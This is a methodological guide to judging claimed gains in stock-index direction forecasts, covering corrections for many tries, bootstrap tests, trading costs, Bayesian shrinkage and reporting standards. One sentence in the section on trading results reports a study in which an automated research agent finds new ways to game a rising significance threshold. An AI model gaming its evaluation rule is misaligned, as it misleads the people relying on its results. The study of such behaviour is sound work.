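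Even when models are correlated, a one-point gain can still be due to chance. Suppose a researcher tries three new networks that are no better than the LSTM and are correlated at 0.7 with it and with one another. The best of the three will beat the LSTM by an average of one percentage point. With 20 networks, the average lead is 2.3 points.

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, simulated this kind of search on ten years of daily returns that contained nothing to predict. The winning strategy was nominally significant 5% of the time with one strategy, 40% with ten and 92% with 50, almost exactly as the formula predicts. With 1,000 strategies, the winner's average return was typically 3.5 standard errors from zero on the data used to select it, but only 0.8 on later data, the same as for an unselected strategy.

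To allow for correlation between strategies, Nikolopoulos calculates their effective number by dividing the square of the number of strategies by the sum of all their squared correlations, including each strategy's correlation of 1 with itself. Twenty models with correlations of 0.7 have an effective number of 400/206, or about 1.9. Treating them as two independent tests would be far too lenient, because if no model has skill, the best of two independent models averages 51.3%, while the best of these 20 averages 52.3%.

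In the simulations too, the effective number worked well when the strategies formed many separate groups of near-copies, but not when they formed one loose group. For 500 strategies with correlations of 0.8, the effective number was 1.6, but the winning strategy was on average twice as many standard errors from zero as that number implied. A researcher who tunes one kind of network usually has one loose group. When Nikolopoulos tuned XGBoost with 400 combinations of settings, the effective number was 2.9, but the winner was nominally significant on the search data in 88% of simulations, partly because such flexible models can fit the quirks of the data used to select them.

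### What counts as a try

A try is any version of the analysis that the researcher could have reported if its test result had been good. Changing the architecture, inputs, forecast horizon, index, decision threshold or test period makes a new try, and discarded runs count too. These choices multiply, so four architectures, three sets of inputs and two thresholds make 24 tries on one index and 72 on three indices.

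Models tried on the validation data do not count toward the correction if the researcher chose the final model without looking at the test data. A search through 1,000 networks then requires no correction to the test result, because only one of them is scored on the test data. But if the researcher sees a disappointing test score, changes the inputs and tests again, both versions count.

Repeated seeds of one fixed configuration count as one try if the researcher reports their average, but every seed counts as a try if the researcher reports the best one. Papers often confuse these cases. In the trading papers that Zhang audited, 13 of the 23 reported trial counts were only repeated seeds, and 9% of papers with a trading test reported a result adjusted for the number of tries.

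A researcher has to decide how many tests to correct for before seeing which results survive, because choosing the number afterward could mean choosing the conclusion. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) rechecks six published p-values on whether one group of stock returns helps predict another. At an overall significance level of 0.01, correcting for 30 tests gives a threshold of 0.00033, which two of the results pass. Correcting for 90 tests lowers the threshold to 0.00011, and only one result passes.

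### Corrections that need only p-values

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests and a significance level of 0.05, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.005. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false positive is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. This limit holds however the tests are correlated.

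Holm's method, from 1979, is never less powerful and takes only a little more work:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Every result before it is significant.

To see why the thresholds can rise, suppose *t* of the null hypotheses are true. When Holm's method first reaches one of them, it has rejected at most *m* − *t* others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*t*. The chance that any of the *t* p-values is that small is at most 0.05.

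Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. To keep this rate at or below 5% across *m* tests, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. The 5% limit holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

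The table applies all three to ten invented p-values, from comparisons of ten new models with the LSTM. The ninth is the ensemble's.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
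| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, five models would be significant. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. The third model's p-value is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, but the model still counts as significant because the fourth model's p-value is below its threshold.

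A paper that claims one particular model is better should control the family-wise error rate. The false discovery rate suits a search for candidates that will be tested again. In *Neural Networks in Financial Trading*, Sermpinis, Karathanasopoulos and colleagues (2019) used the false discovery rate to screen 200 networks trading three stock indices. They accepted that about 10% of the selected networks would be false discoveries, with no way to tell from the method which ones.

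Their version also estimates how many of the networks have no skill. The p-values of models with no skill are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 40% of them should be above 0.6. If 60 of 200 networks had p-values above 0.6, roughly 150 would have no skill, and on average 1.5 of those would have a p-value below 0.01.

Confidence intervals need the same correction. If the ensemble was one of 20 models compared with the LSTM, each interval should extend 3.02 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. The interval for its one-point gain widens from (−2.4, +4.4) to (−4.2, +6.2) points. The stricter threshold also makes real gains harder to detect. At a discordant share of 15%, detecting a one-point gain with 80% power takes 89 years of test days instead of 47.

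### Two significant results among pretrained models

In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) tested 11 models on the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta. Six were pretrained models, like the TimesFM model that Cheung adapted, and were used without further training. The other five were neural networks trained separately on each stock. Every model received the latest 512 returns and forecast the next 20 trading days, in ten successive windows between August 2024 and February 2026.

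The paper reports ten p-values from one-sided Diebold–Mariano tests comparing the models' absolute errors with those of a zero-return forecast. Two are below 0.05 (Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google, both 0.0421), and the other eight are above 0.59.

Neither result remains significant after correcting for the ten printed tests. Bonferroni and Holm both require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.005, and Benjamini–Hochberg requires the second smallest to be at most 0.010.

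Ten is also too low a count. Eleven models, five stocks and two ways of calculating returns make 110 comparisons, or 55 if the two calculations are counted as one because their daily results are nearly the same. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.0005 or 0.0009. For each stock, the printed tests cover the model with the lowest test error and one other model. If 11 independent models were no better than the benchmark, their lowest p-value would be 0.0421 or less 38% of the time. Across five stocks, about two would have a lowest p-value that small by chance, and two did. The expected number would be smaller if the models were correlated or if some were worse than the benchmark.

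Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin call their p-values uncorrected and exploratory. They expect that correcting them would not change their main conclusion that reliable improvements are rare. That expectation is fair, but the correction reduces the number of improvements shown from two to zero.

The size of the two gains is another reason for doubt. Moirai-2.0's error on Google was 22.9% lower than the benchmark's. If returns follow a bell curve, a reduction that large means the model explained about 40% of the variation in daily returns, while the usual figure, according to the paper, is below 1%. A scoring problem is a more likely explanation than forecasting skill.

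In the full results, the benchmark's error can be calculated from each model's error and percentage improvement, and it should be the same for every model on the same stock and days. For Apple's log returns, it is 0.0101 when calculated from TimesFM-2.5's figures and 0.0121 from Chronos's, so the models' scores apparently do not all come from the same days. TimesFM-2.5 is listed as the winner on Apple because it had the lowest error, even though it did worse than the benchmark and Chronos did slightly better than the benchmark.

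### Testing the best model with the bootstrap

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible correlation between tests, so they are stricter than necessary when the models are similar. A researcher who has kept every model's daily results can measure the correlation instead. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) introduced a bootstrap test of whether the best of many models beats a baseline. The null hypothesis is that none of them does. For directional accuracy, the test works as follows.

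1. For each model and day, subtract the baseline's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the model's.
2. Average these differences over the test period for each model. The largest average is the best model's observed advantage.
3. Resample the test days in blocks, using the same resampled days for every model.
4. Calculate each model's average in the new sample and subtract its original average. Record the largest result.
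5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of recorded results that are at least as large as the observed advantage.

The subtraction in step 4 removes any real advantage, so the recorded values show how well the luckiest model would do if every model were as good as the baseline. Resampling the same days for all models preserves the correlation between their results. Near-copies of a model do well or badly on the same resamples, so adding them hardly changes the largest value.

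White tried the Reality Check on forecasts of the S&P 500's daily direction. He took 29 technical indicators, such as recent price trends, and built one linear model for every possible set of three, which made 3,654 models. Over 758 days from June 1991 to May 1994, the best model was right 54.7% of the time. The baseline, which forecast from the average past return, was right 50.8% of the time, or on 30 fewer days. The best model had a p-value of 0.0036 when it was tested as if it had been the only model, but 0.204 under the Reality Check, which accounts for all 3,654.

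A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654 and given a p-value of 1. The Reality Check accounts for the correlation between the models, so its p-value was much lower, about what 63 independent tries would give. Even so, a search of this kind could easily produce a lead of almost four points over three years by luck.

Adding poor models can weaken the Reality Check. Step 4 treats every model as if it were equal to the baseline, so a model with no chance of winning can still raise the threshold for the others. Models that often disagree with the baseline also have noisier averages and tend to produce the largest values. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability divides each model's average by its standard error. It also stops treating clearly inferior models as equal to the baseline, which in a 500-day test means models more than about 1.9 standard errors behind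 it. *Profitability of simple stationary technical trading rules with high-frequency data* (2017), a study of Chinese index futures, uses Hansen's test because it is usually more powerful.

Neither test identifies every model that beats the baseline. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's stepwise method, also from 2005, does. It finds the threshold that the largest bootstrap result exceeds only 5% of the time and accepts every model whose advantage is above that threshold. It then removes those models, recalculates the threshold from the rest and repeats until no more models pass. The procedure is a version of Holm's method that accounts for correlation between the models, and it also controls the family-wise error rate.

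The model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, needs no baseline. Its null hypothesis, as *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) explains, is that all models in the current set are equally good. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the researcher removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. With a long enough test period, the final set contains the best model at least 95% of the time. When the data are uninformative, the set stays large. In the running example, it would contain both the LSTM and the ensemble.

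| Question | Suitable method | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does any model beat the baseline? | Reality Check or Hansen's test | Daily results of every model tried |
| Which models beat the baseline? | Romano–Wolf | Daily results of every model tried |
| Which models beat the baseline, if daily results are missing? | Holm | All p-values |
| Which models deserve another test? | Benjamini–Hochberg | All p-values |
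| Which models might be the best? | Model confidence set | Daily results of every model tried |

The Python library arch includes the four bootstrap methods. All of them fail if the researcher leaves out the models dropped early for poor results.

### Trading results

Researchers who rank models by trading profit can use the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's Sharpe ratio with the highest one expected if none of the strategies tried had skill. Over a two-year test, the annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy without skill has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the best of 20 independent strategies without skill averages about 1.3. A ratio of 1.3 for the best of 20 is therefore not evidence of skill. The threshold rises with the number of strategies and the spread of their results, and the calculation also allows for skewed returns and extreme days. The result is a probability,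 and 0.95 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

The probability of backtest overfitting measures whether the best strategy in one part of the data also does well in the rest. A researcher divides the test history into, say, 16 blocks, which gives 12,870 ways of choosing eight. For each choice, the researcher finds the best strategy on those eight blocks and checks its rank on the other eight. The probability is the share of choices for which that strategy ranks in the bottom half on the other eight. Picking strategies at random would give about 50%.

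Both statistics assume that the returns were calculated correctly. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that the same strategy can have different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, and no correction for the number of models tried accounts for that difference.

Automated research makes the number of models tried grow much faster, because an AI agent can propose strategies continuously and score each on the same data. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) describes an agent that accepts any strategy with a *t*-statistic of at least 3.0, however many it has tried. In a two-sided test, that threshold corrects for about 18 tries. The study instead raises the threshold as the agent's own count grows, and finds that this gives the agent new ways to game the rule.

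### When nobody knows the count

The corrections so far require a complete list of the models tried. Nikolopoulos objects that in machine learning the number is often unknown, because software adjusts thousands of settings and each choice depends on earlier results. The alternative is to simulate returns that have realistic volatility but no predictable direction, then run the whole workflow on them, including selecting inputs, tuning and choosing a winner. Repeating this many times shows how accurate the winning model tends to look by chance.

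Mesfin's shuffling test can also correct for the number of models tried if the researcher repeats the entire model search after each shuffle. Retraining only the winning model would not account for the luck involved in choosing it.

Nikolopoulos applied the audit to a deep-learning model that traded a fund tracking the S&P 500. On days after 2015, which were not used to build the model, it beat buying and holding by 0.39% a year (p = 0.931). It traded on 69% of days in calm markets and 89% in turbulent ones because volatility pushed its scores past fixed thresholds. The same workflow traded on 69% and 79% of days when run on simulated returns with no predictable direction, so the extra trading in turbulent markets is not evidence that the model found useful signals.

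An audit of this kind covers only the steps a computer can repeat, so it misses choices the researcher made by hand, such as dropping an index that gave poor results. It also has little power to detect weak signals. In simulations with ten years of data, the procedure detected a weak signal 16% of the time when the signal was often active, and about 5% of the time when the signal was rarely active, which is no better than chance.

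### One market history, many research teams

Even when a researcher tries only one model, the published result may in effect have been selected from many, because other teams have tested their models on the same days. If 200 teams each test one model with no skill on the last ten years of the S&P 500, about ten will find a significant advantage at the 0.05 level, and each can truthfully report a single comparison. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will mostly see those ten.

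Repeating a study on the same years does little to show that a gain is real. A pattern that worked by luck from 2015 to 2024 will appear for every team that tests on those years. Researchers also borrow architectures and inputs that did well in earlier papers, so their designs already contain information about the test period.

No single paper can correct for the models that other teams tried and discarded, because its authors cannot count them. A partial solution is to estimate what others could have tried. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White expanded the 26 trading rules of an earlier study to the much larger universe from which they came, then applied the Reality Check to all of it, using 100 years of daily data on the Dow Jones index.

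White also showed how teams could jointly account for the models they try. The Reality Check requires only the best advantage so far and the largest value from each resample, so a team using 500 resamples can pass on the results of its search as 501 numbers. The next team tests its own model on the same resampled days and updates those numbers. Teams can keep their models private, but they all have to use the same test period and baseline and report their failures.

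A holdout used once is easier to arrange. The researcher sets aside the latest data, makes every choice without it, scores the final model on it once and publishes the result, good or bad. After that, the holdout is ordinary validation data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, kept such a holdout in a study of networks that rank 2,000 Tokyo stocks, some with a simulated quantum circuit as one layer. They also applied Romano–Wolf corrections and calculated deflated Sharpe ratios, the best of which was 0.17. Their earlier paper had reported a Sharpe ratio 72% above the best conventional model's, based on 22 test days. When they rescored the models on 241 days, the advantage was no longer significant.

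Testing on a holdout removes the bias from searching over many models, but the result is still noisy, so a single year of data can reliably reveal only large gains. A holdout from the past is also not entirely unseen, because a researcher who remembers the crash of March 2020 may choose inputs that would have helped during it.

A researcher can instead limit the number of tries by registering a dated, public plan that names the models, baseline, test period, measure and main comparison before scoring anything. A single main comparison needs no correction. If there are several, the plan can fix their order, and the researcher tests each at the 0.05 level until one is not significant. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 0.05 without lowering any threshold, but no comparison after the first non-significant result can count as significant. Upadhyay's analysis plan for index futures partly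 followed this approach.

The days after a model is published are the only ones that no team could have used in the search that produced it. The researcher publishes the trained model with a date, and anyone can score it on the days that follow. *The Price of Thought* (2026) notes that many published market patterns weaken after publication, which is a reason to insist on later data. A pattern may weaken because the original result was lucky or because traders have since exploited a real pattern, and the later scores alone are not enough to determine which.

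Confirming a one-point gain on new trading days would still take decades, but larger gains take much less time. If a published gain of four points is real and the discordant share is 15%, a test on about three years of new days has an 80% chance of confirming it.

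## Saying what the result shows and what it is worth

A real one-point gain in directional accuracy can be worth about 4% of the invested sum a year before trading costs, but an ordinary test is far too short to confirm a gain that small. Authors therefore need to report separately what a gain would be worth and how strong the evidence for it is.

### From accuracy to returns

The simplest strategy based on a directional forecast buys the index when the forecast is "up" and sells it short (which earns money if the price falls) when the forecast is "down". If the index moves by 0.7% in either direction, the strategy gains 0.7% when the forecast is right and loses 0.7% when it is wrong. For a model with accuracy *p* whose successes are unrelated to the size of the move,

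average daily return = (2*p* − 1) × average absolute move.

If returns follow a bell curve centered at zero with standard deviation σ, the average absolute move is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. When σ is 1%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.02 × 0.80% = 0.016% a day. This is 1.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about 4% over 252 trading days. A strategy that moves into cash instead of selling short gains half as much.

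The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its standard deviation. The strategy's returns vary about as much as the index's, because reversing a return's sign does not change its size. So σ cancels, and

annual Sharpe ratio = √252 × √(2/π) × (2*p* − 1) = 12.7 × (2*p* − 1).

Each point of accuracy adds about 0.25. An accuracy of 53% gives a ratio of 0.76, and 54% gives 1.01.

Other assumptions give different figures. *Breaking the Trend* (2025) includes a formula by Emmanuel Acar for forecasts and returns that jointly follow a bell curve. This formula and the arcsine formula that Pfeffer and colleagues use together give about 0.40 per point, because such forecasts are right more often when the move is large. Real returns have more extreme days than a bell curve, which makes the average move smaller relative to the standard deviation. If the average move is 0.70σ and forecasts are right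 equally often on large and small moves, a point adds 0.22.

### When a model is right on the wrong days

*Directional Price Forecasting in the Continuous Intraday Market* (2025), a study of electricity trading, gives an example of a model that has high accuracy but loses money. The model correctly predicts moves of €1 and €2 but gets a €10 move wrong, so it is right two times out of three and loses €7.

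A researcher can measure this effect by adding up the absolute moves on the days the model got right and dividing by the total for all days. Replacing *p* with this share makes the return formula exact, without assuming a bell curve or independence. In the electricity example, the share is 3/13, or 23%.

Only the discordant days matter when comparing what two models earn before costs. In the running example, the ensemble was right on 40 of them and the LSTM on 35. If the average move on the LSTM's 35 days was more than 14% larger than on the ensemble's 40, the LSTM would have earned more despite being less accurate.

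In a bitcoin study by Pfeffer and colleagues, a model trained to minimize absolute error predicted the direction of 15-minute moves with 51.0% accuracy, but was right on only 47.3% of moves larger than one standard deviation. Its annualized Sharpe ratio was −4.97 before costs. The test lasted about 21 days, and the accuracy on large moves has a standard error of about two points, so the model may not have a lasting weakness on large moves. But over those three weeks, predicting direction correctly more than half the time clearly did not make the model profitable.

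Higher accuracy can also coincide with a lower Sharpe ratio over decades. Döbelt (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series*, forecast which S&P 500 stocks would beat the median stock each day. An LSTM with added economic inputs was significantly more accurate than a random forest (p = 0.044), but its Sharpe ratio was 0.27, compared with 0.53 for the random forest.

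A third problem is that a correct forecast may earn less than the trade costs. *WaVeFuse* (2026) reports 70.5% accuracy on a German stock index, far above what careful studies of daily direction usually find. But only 46.6% of its trading days were profitable, because many of the moves it predicted correctly were too small to cover a trading cost of 10 basis points. The strategy still made money because its winning trades were larger than its losing ones.

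### What trading costs take away

Switching from owning an index to selling it short means trading two units, where a unit is the sum invested, one to sell the holding and one to open the short position. Nikolopoulos counts costs this way. If forecasts are evenly split between rises and falls and independent from day to day, the strategy switches on half of days, so it trades one unit a day on average. The table shows how far above 50% its accuracy must be to cover its costs, under the same assumptions as before and with 1% daily volatility.

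| Cost per unit traded | Accuracy needed above 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.15 basis points | 0.1 points |
| 2 basis points | 1.3 points |
| 5 basis points | 3.1 points |
| 10 basis points | 6.3 points |
| 20 basis points | 12.5 points |

The lowest cost comes from State Street's *SPY liquidity*, which estimates the cost of trading $25 million of the company's S&P 500 fund over half an hour at midday in June 2026. State Street sells the fund, and its estimate is for calm conditions, but its *Comparing SPY and SPYM* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices stayed below one basis point even in the sell-off of April 2025. The table leaves out the fees that short sellers pay to borrow shares.

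Individual stocks cost more to trade. Döbelt assumes a cost of two basis points each time a position in a large US stock is opened or closed. In *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025), a random forest picked S&P 500 stocks daily and earned about 9.7 basis points a day before estimated trading costs of 4.0. *The Red Queen's Trap* (2025) describes a high-frequency trading system whose models were right 51.2% of the time. With a cost of 0.1% per trade and wins and losses of about 1% each, they had to be right 55% of the time to break even.

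Many studies ignore these costs. In Henry Zhang's audit, 38 of the 75 papers with a trading test deducted none. Another 30 used a flat rate, typically 5 to 20 basis points, and seven estimated costs from data.

Reporting the break-even cost lets readers compare it with their own trading costs. The break-even cost is the average return before costs divided by the average volume traded, and it can be low. The ensemble in the running example was right on three more days than the always-up rule, which needs no trading after the first purchase. That 0.6-point lead is worth about one basis point a day. If the ensemble's "up" and "down" forecasts came in random order, it would trade 0.64 units a day, so its advantage would disappear at a cost of 1.5 basis points per unit.

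Chen and colleagues calculated break-even costs for 11 models that ranked Tokyo stocks. Ten lost money on average before any costs, and the other broke even at a cost of 0.49 basis points. Averaging only the profitable individual tests would have given break-even costs of 1.6 to 5.0 basis points, which they call "far more flattering".

When two models trade equally often, their trading costs cancel out in the comparison, so a one-point gain over an existing model can be worth the full 1.6 basis points a day, even if neither model is profitable after costs.

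### Directional accuracy and R-squared

Researchers who forecast the size of returns often report out-of-sample R-squared, the percentage by which a model reduces squared error compared with a simple forecast. Values are usually close to zero and often negative, even for models that predict direction fairly well. Cheng Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy*, shows why:

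R² = κ(2*p* − 1)².

The formula compares the model with a forecast of no change. It assumes that the model's chance of being right does not depend on the size of the move, that volatility is predictable but the size of each day's move relative to it is not, and that the forecasts are scaled to minimize squared error. The best forecast is then the predicted direction times (2*p* − 1) times the expected absolute move, and squaring it gives the formula. The constant κ depends on the distribution of returns. It is 0.64 for a bell curve, and Cheng Zhang estimates 0.55 for the S&P 500.

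In Cheng Zhang's model with κ = 0.55, an accuracy of 53% corresponds to an R-squared of 0.20%, and 54% to 0.35%. The arcsine formula gives 0.9% and 1.6% for the same accuracies. The formula allows some forecasts to be stronger than others, while in the model every forecast is equally likely to be right.

A tiny R-squared can still be valuable. If volatility is constant, Cheng Zhang's R-squared equals the square of the strategy's daily Sharpe ratio, so an R-squared of 0.4% corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.

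A negative R-squared does not rule out directional skill either, because the forecasts may be too large. If every forecast is as large as a typical move, the same algebra gives R² = κ(4*p* − 3), which is negative unless the model gets the direction right more than 75% of the time. Cheng Zhang's simulations with S&P 500 and Dow Jones data also produced negative values for oversized forecasts with modest directional skill. Sampling noise sometimes made R-squared negative even for forecasts of the ideal size.

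### A valuable gain that no usual test can confirm

Confirming a one-point gain in accuracy takes 47 years when the discordant share is 15%, but confirming the resulting difference in profit takes about 73. Profits take longer to compare because daily moves vary in size, which adds noise that a count of correct days leaves out. On each discordant day, the two strategies' returns differ by twice the day's move, so the daily difference has a standard deviation of about 0.77% when daily volatility is 1%. The average difference is 0.016%, and with these values the sample-size formula gives about 18,500 trading days.

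In Döbelt's results, an LSTM that used information about each company's sector had a Sharpe ratio of 0.69, against 0.53 for the random forest. An improvement of that size would be valuable to an investor, but over 6,793 trading days it was not statistically significant (p = 0.204).

A gain that is not statistically significant may therefore still be valuable, but its potential value doesn't make it more likely to be real. An investor who can switch models at no cost might reasonably choose the ensemble on weak evidence, while a researcher claiming that ensembles forecast better needs much stronger evidence.

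### How much of the gain to believe

Bayesian statistics combines a test result with a prior, which describes how plausible different gains were before the test. For daily index direction, a reasonable prior is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Under this prior, gains and losses are equally likely, and there is a 95% chance that the models' true accuracies differ by at most about one point.

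The observed gain in the running example is 1.0 points, with a standard error of 1.73. If *s* is the prior's standard deviation and *e* is the standard error,

expected gain = observed gain × *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) = 1.0 × 0.25/(0.25 + 2.99) = 0.08 points.

Statisticians call this shrinkage because the estimate moves toward the center of the prior. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of *se*/√(*s*² + *e*²) = 0.48 points, so the probability that the true gain is positive is about 56%. With a flat prior, under which every gain is equally plausible, the probability is 72%. Significant results from short tests also shrink sharply. A gain of 3.4 points, just large enough to be significant in this test, would shrink to 0.26 points.

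An author could choose a prior that favors the new model. Reporting results under several priors lets readers see how much the choice matters.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Expected gain | Probability of a positive gain | Probability of a gain above one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 0.02 points | 53% | below 1% |
| 0.5 points | 0.08 points | 56% | 3% |
| 1 point | 0.25 points | 61% | 19% |
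| 2 points | 0.57 points | 67% | 37% |
| Flat | 1.00 points | 72% | 50% |

No prior in the table makes it safe to conclude that the ensemble is better. A prior centered above zero would give a higher probability, but most of that probability would come from the prior rather than the test. With a center of +0.2 points and a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability of a positive gain is 66% before the test and 71% after it. The choice of prior would matter much less after 47 years of testing. If the observed gain were still one point, every prior in the table would give at least about a 95% chance that the ensemble was better.

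Past results can also help set the prior. Suppose 20 similar comparisons, each on a separate test period, produced gains with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.73 points, so the standard deviation of the real differences would be √(1.8² − 1.73²) = 0.5 points. An estimate from only 20 comparisons is very rough, and it would be too high if researchers had published only their best results. *Breaking the Trend* describes a related method from portfolio selection, Philippe Jorion's 1986 estimator, which shrinks the average returns of different assets toward a common value.

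### Claiming that two models perform alike

Authors sometimes want to claim that a model that needs less computation is as good as one that needs more. A non-significant difference does not establish this, and neither does a high Bayesian probability if it comes from the prior. With the 0.5-point prior, the probability that the ensemble and the LSTM are within one point of each other is 96%, but it was already 95% before the test.

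An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and the null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least that much. Researchers usually run two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and can claim equivalence only if both are significant. At the 0.05 level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test has a 5% error rate, which leaves 5% outside the interval at each end.

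For the running example, the 90% interval is 1.0 ± 1.645 × 1.73, or −1.8 to +3.8 points. The test could therefore establish equivalence only with a margin above 3.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of two models for classifying medical images, reports the smallest margin that would establish equivalence so that readers can apply their own standard.

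The margin needs a practical reason. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* uses a margin of three images per hundred because a doctor reviews the model's output. For an index forecast, the reason can be financial. If a news feed costs $40,000 a year and an investor manages $1 million, the feed has to add about one point of accuracy to pay for itself. An investor with $100 million would need a much smaller margin.

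If the two models are in fact equally accurate, the number of test days needed for 80% power is

*n* = 8.56 × discordant share/margin².

The 8.56 is (1.645 + 1.28)², where 1.28 comes from splitting the 20% risk of failure between the two sides. With a one-point margin, the test needs about 12,800 days (51 years) at a discordant share of 15%, or 4,300 days (17 years) at 5%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 6.18 instead of 8.56, which gives only 60% power. With 8.56, one of its examples needs about 3,780 test questions, not the 2,730 stated.

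Too little data can make an equivalence test almost certain to fail. Knopov and Shvai revisited a comparison of two training methods whose average scores differed by less than 0.006. With only two runs of each method and an equivalence margin of 0.01, the test gave p = 0.33. They estimate that it had about a 3% chance of succeeding, and that 80% power would have required 12 runs of each method.

Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model performed as well as the original. None defined "as well" with a numerical margin set in advance. Two models with identical accuracy can also behave differently. The two models had exactly the same score in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Two index-forecasting models with equal accuracy can likewise lead to different trades and different returns.

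### Wording the claim

A typical overstated abstract might read: "The proposed ensemble significantly outperforms the LSTM, reaching 54.0% accuracy and demonstrating its value for trading." The running example has no significant difference and no trading result. The right wording depends on the results.

A clear gain might come from a 5,000-day test in which only the ensemble is right on 425 days and only the LSTM on 325:

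> "Over 5,000 test days, the ensemble predicted direction correctly 2.0 percentage points more often than the LSTM (95% interval 0.9 to 3.1, exact McNemar p < 0.001). This study did not test trading profits."

The running example is inconclusive:

> "The ensemble was right on 270 of 500 test days and the LSTM on 265. The 95% interval for the difference, −2.4 to +4.4 percentage points, is too wide to show which model is more accurate."

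Calling these two models "comparable" or "on par" would be another overstatement.

The third outcome is a real gain that is too small to matter. Suppose that adding the $40,000 news feed changes only 100 of 5,000 forecasts, making 62 of them right and 38 wrong:

> "The news feed raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points (90% interval 0.2 to 0.8, exact McNemar p = 0.02). That gain is less than the one point needed to cover the feed's cost, a threshold set before the test."

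An author could correctly describe a rise in accuracy from 53% to 54% as a gain of one percentage point, a 1.9% improvement, or a 33% larger lead over a coin toss, but only the first makes the size of the gain clear.

### What a results table must state

Henry Zhang proposes six lines of information for every trading study, and Singh proposes five for every claim of equivalence. Adapted to index forecasting and combined with the tests described so far, they give the following list, with notes below the table for anything that does not fit in a column:

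- the first and last test dates, the number of test days, and the time of day when the model makes its forecast
- the share of days on which the index rose, and the accuracy of always forecasting a rise on the same days
- the number of correct days for each model, along with its accuracy
- the number of days on which only the new model was right, and the number on which only the old one was
- the gain in percentage points, its 95% interval, and the name and p-value of the test
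- the block length or other correction used for dependent days
- the number of training runs, the average and spread of their scores, and the number of networks in each ensemble
- the number of models and settings tried on the test data, and the correction for them
- the margin and the 90% interval, if the authors claim equivalence
- the average return, volume traded and break-even cost, if the authors claim that the model is useful for trading

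A Sharpe ratio also needs a stated time unit. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) gives a ratio of 0.17 for buying and holding US stocks from 1981 to 2021, next to annualized return and volatility. The ratio appears to be monthly, which makes it about 0.6 when annualized.

Authors should also publish a small file with one row per test day, containing the date, the index's return and each model's forecast. Readers can then recalculate the accuracies, paired tests and break-even cost, or compare the models with a different baseline.

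## Checking a published claim from its own numbers

Few authors publish their daily forecasts, but a reader can still check many claims with a calculator and public market data. The steps below use numbers that most papers include.

1. Find the first and last test dates and the number of test days.
2. Multiply each accuracy by that number to get the number of correct days.
3. Check that each result is a whole number, allowing for rounding.
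4. Recalculate the Wilson interval from the count, and look up how often the index rose in the same period.
5. Subtract the old model's count from the new one's. A net gain of *k* days has an exact two-sided p-value of at least 2¹⁻ᵏ.
6. Count every model, setting and ensemble that the authors scored on the test days.
7. Find out whether the authors chose the winner on validation data or on the test days.

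Step 3 is a version of the GRIM test, which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published in 2017 for psychology papers. The average of 20 whole-number ratings must be a multiple of 0.05, so a printed average of 3.47 is impossible. The same check works for accuracy because accuracy is an average of ones and zeros. Over 500 test days, accuracy must be a multiple of 0.2%, so a model can score 54.0% but not 54.1%.

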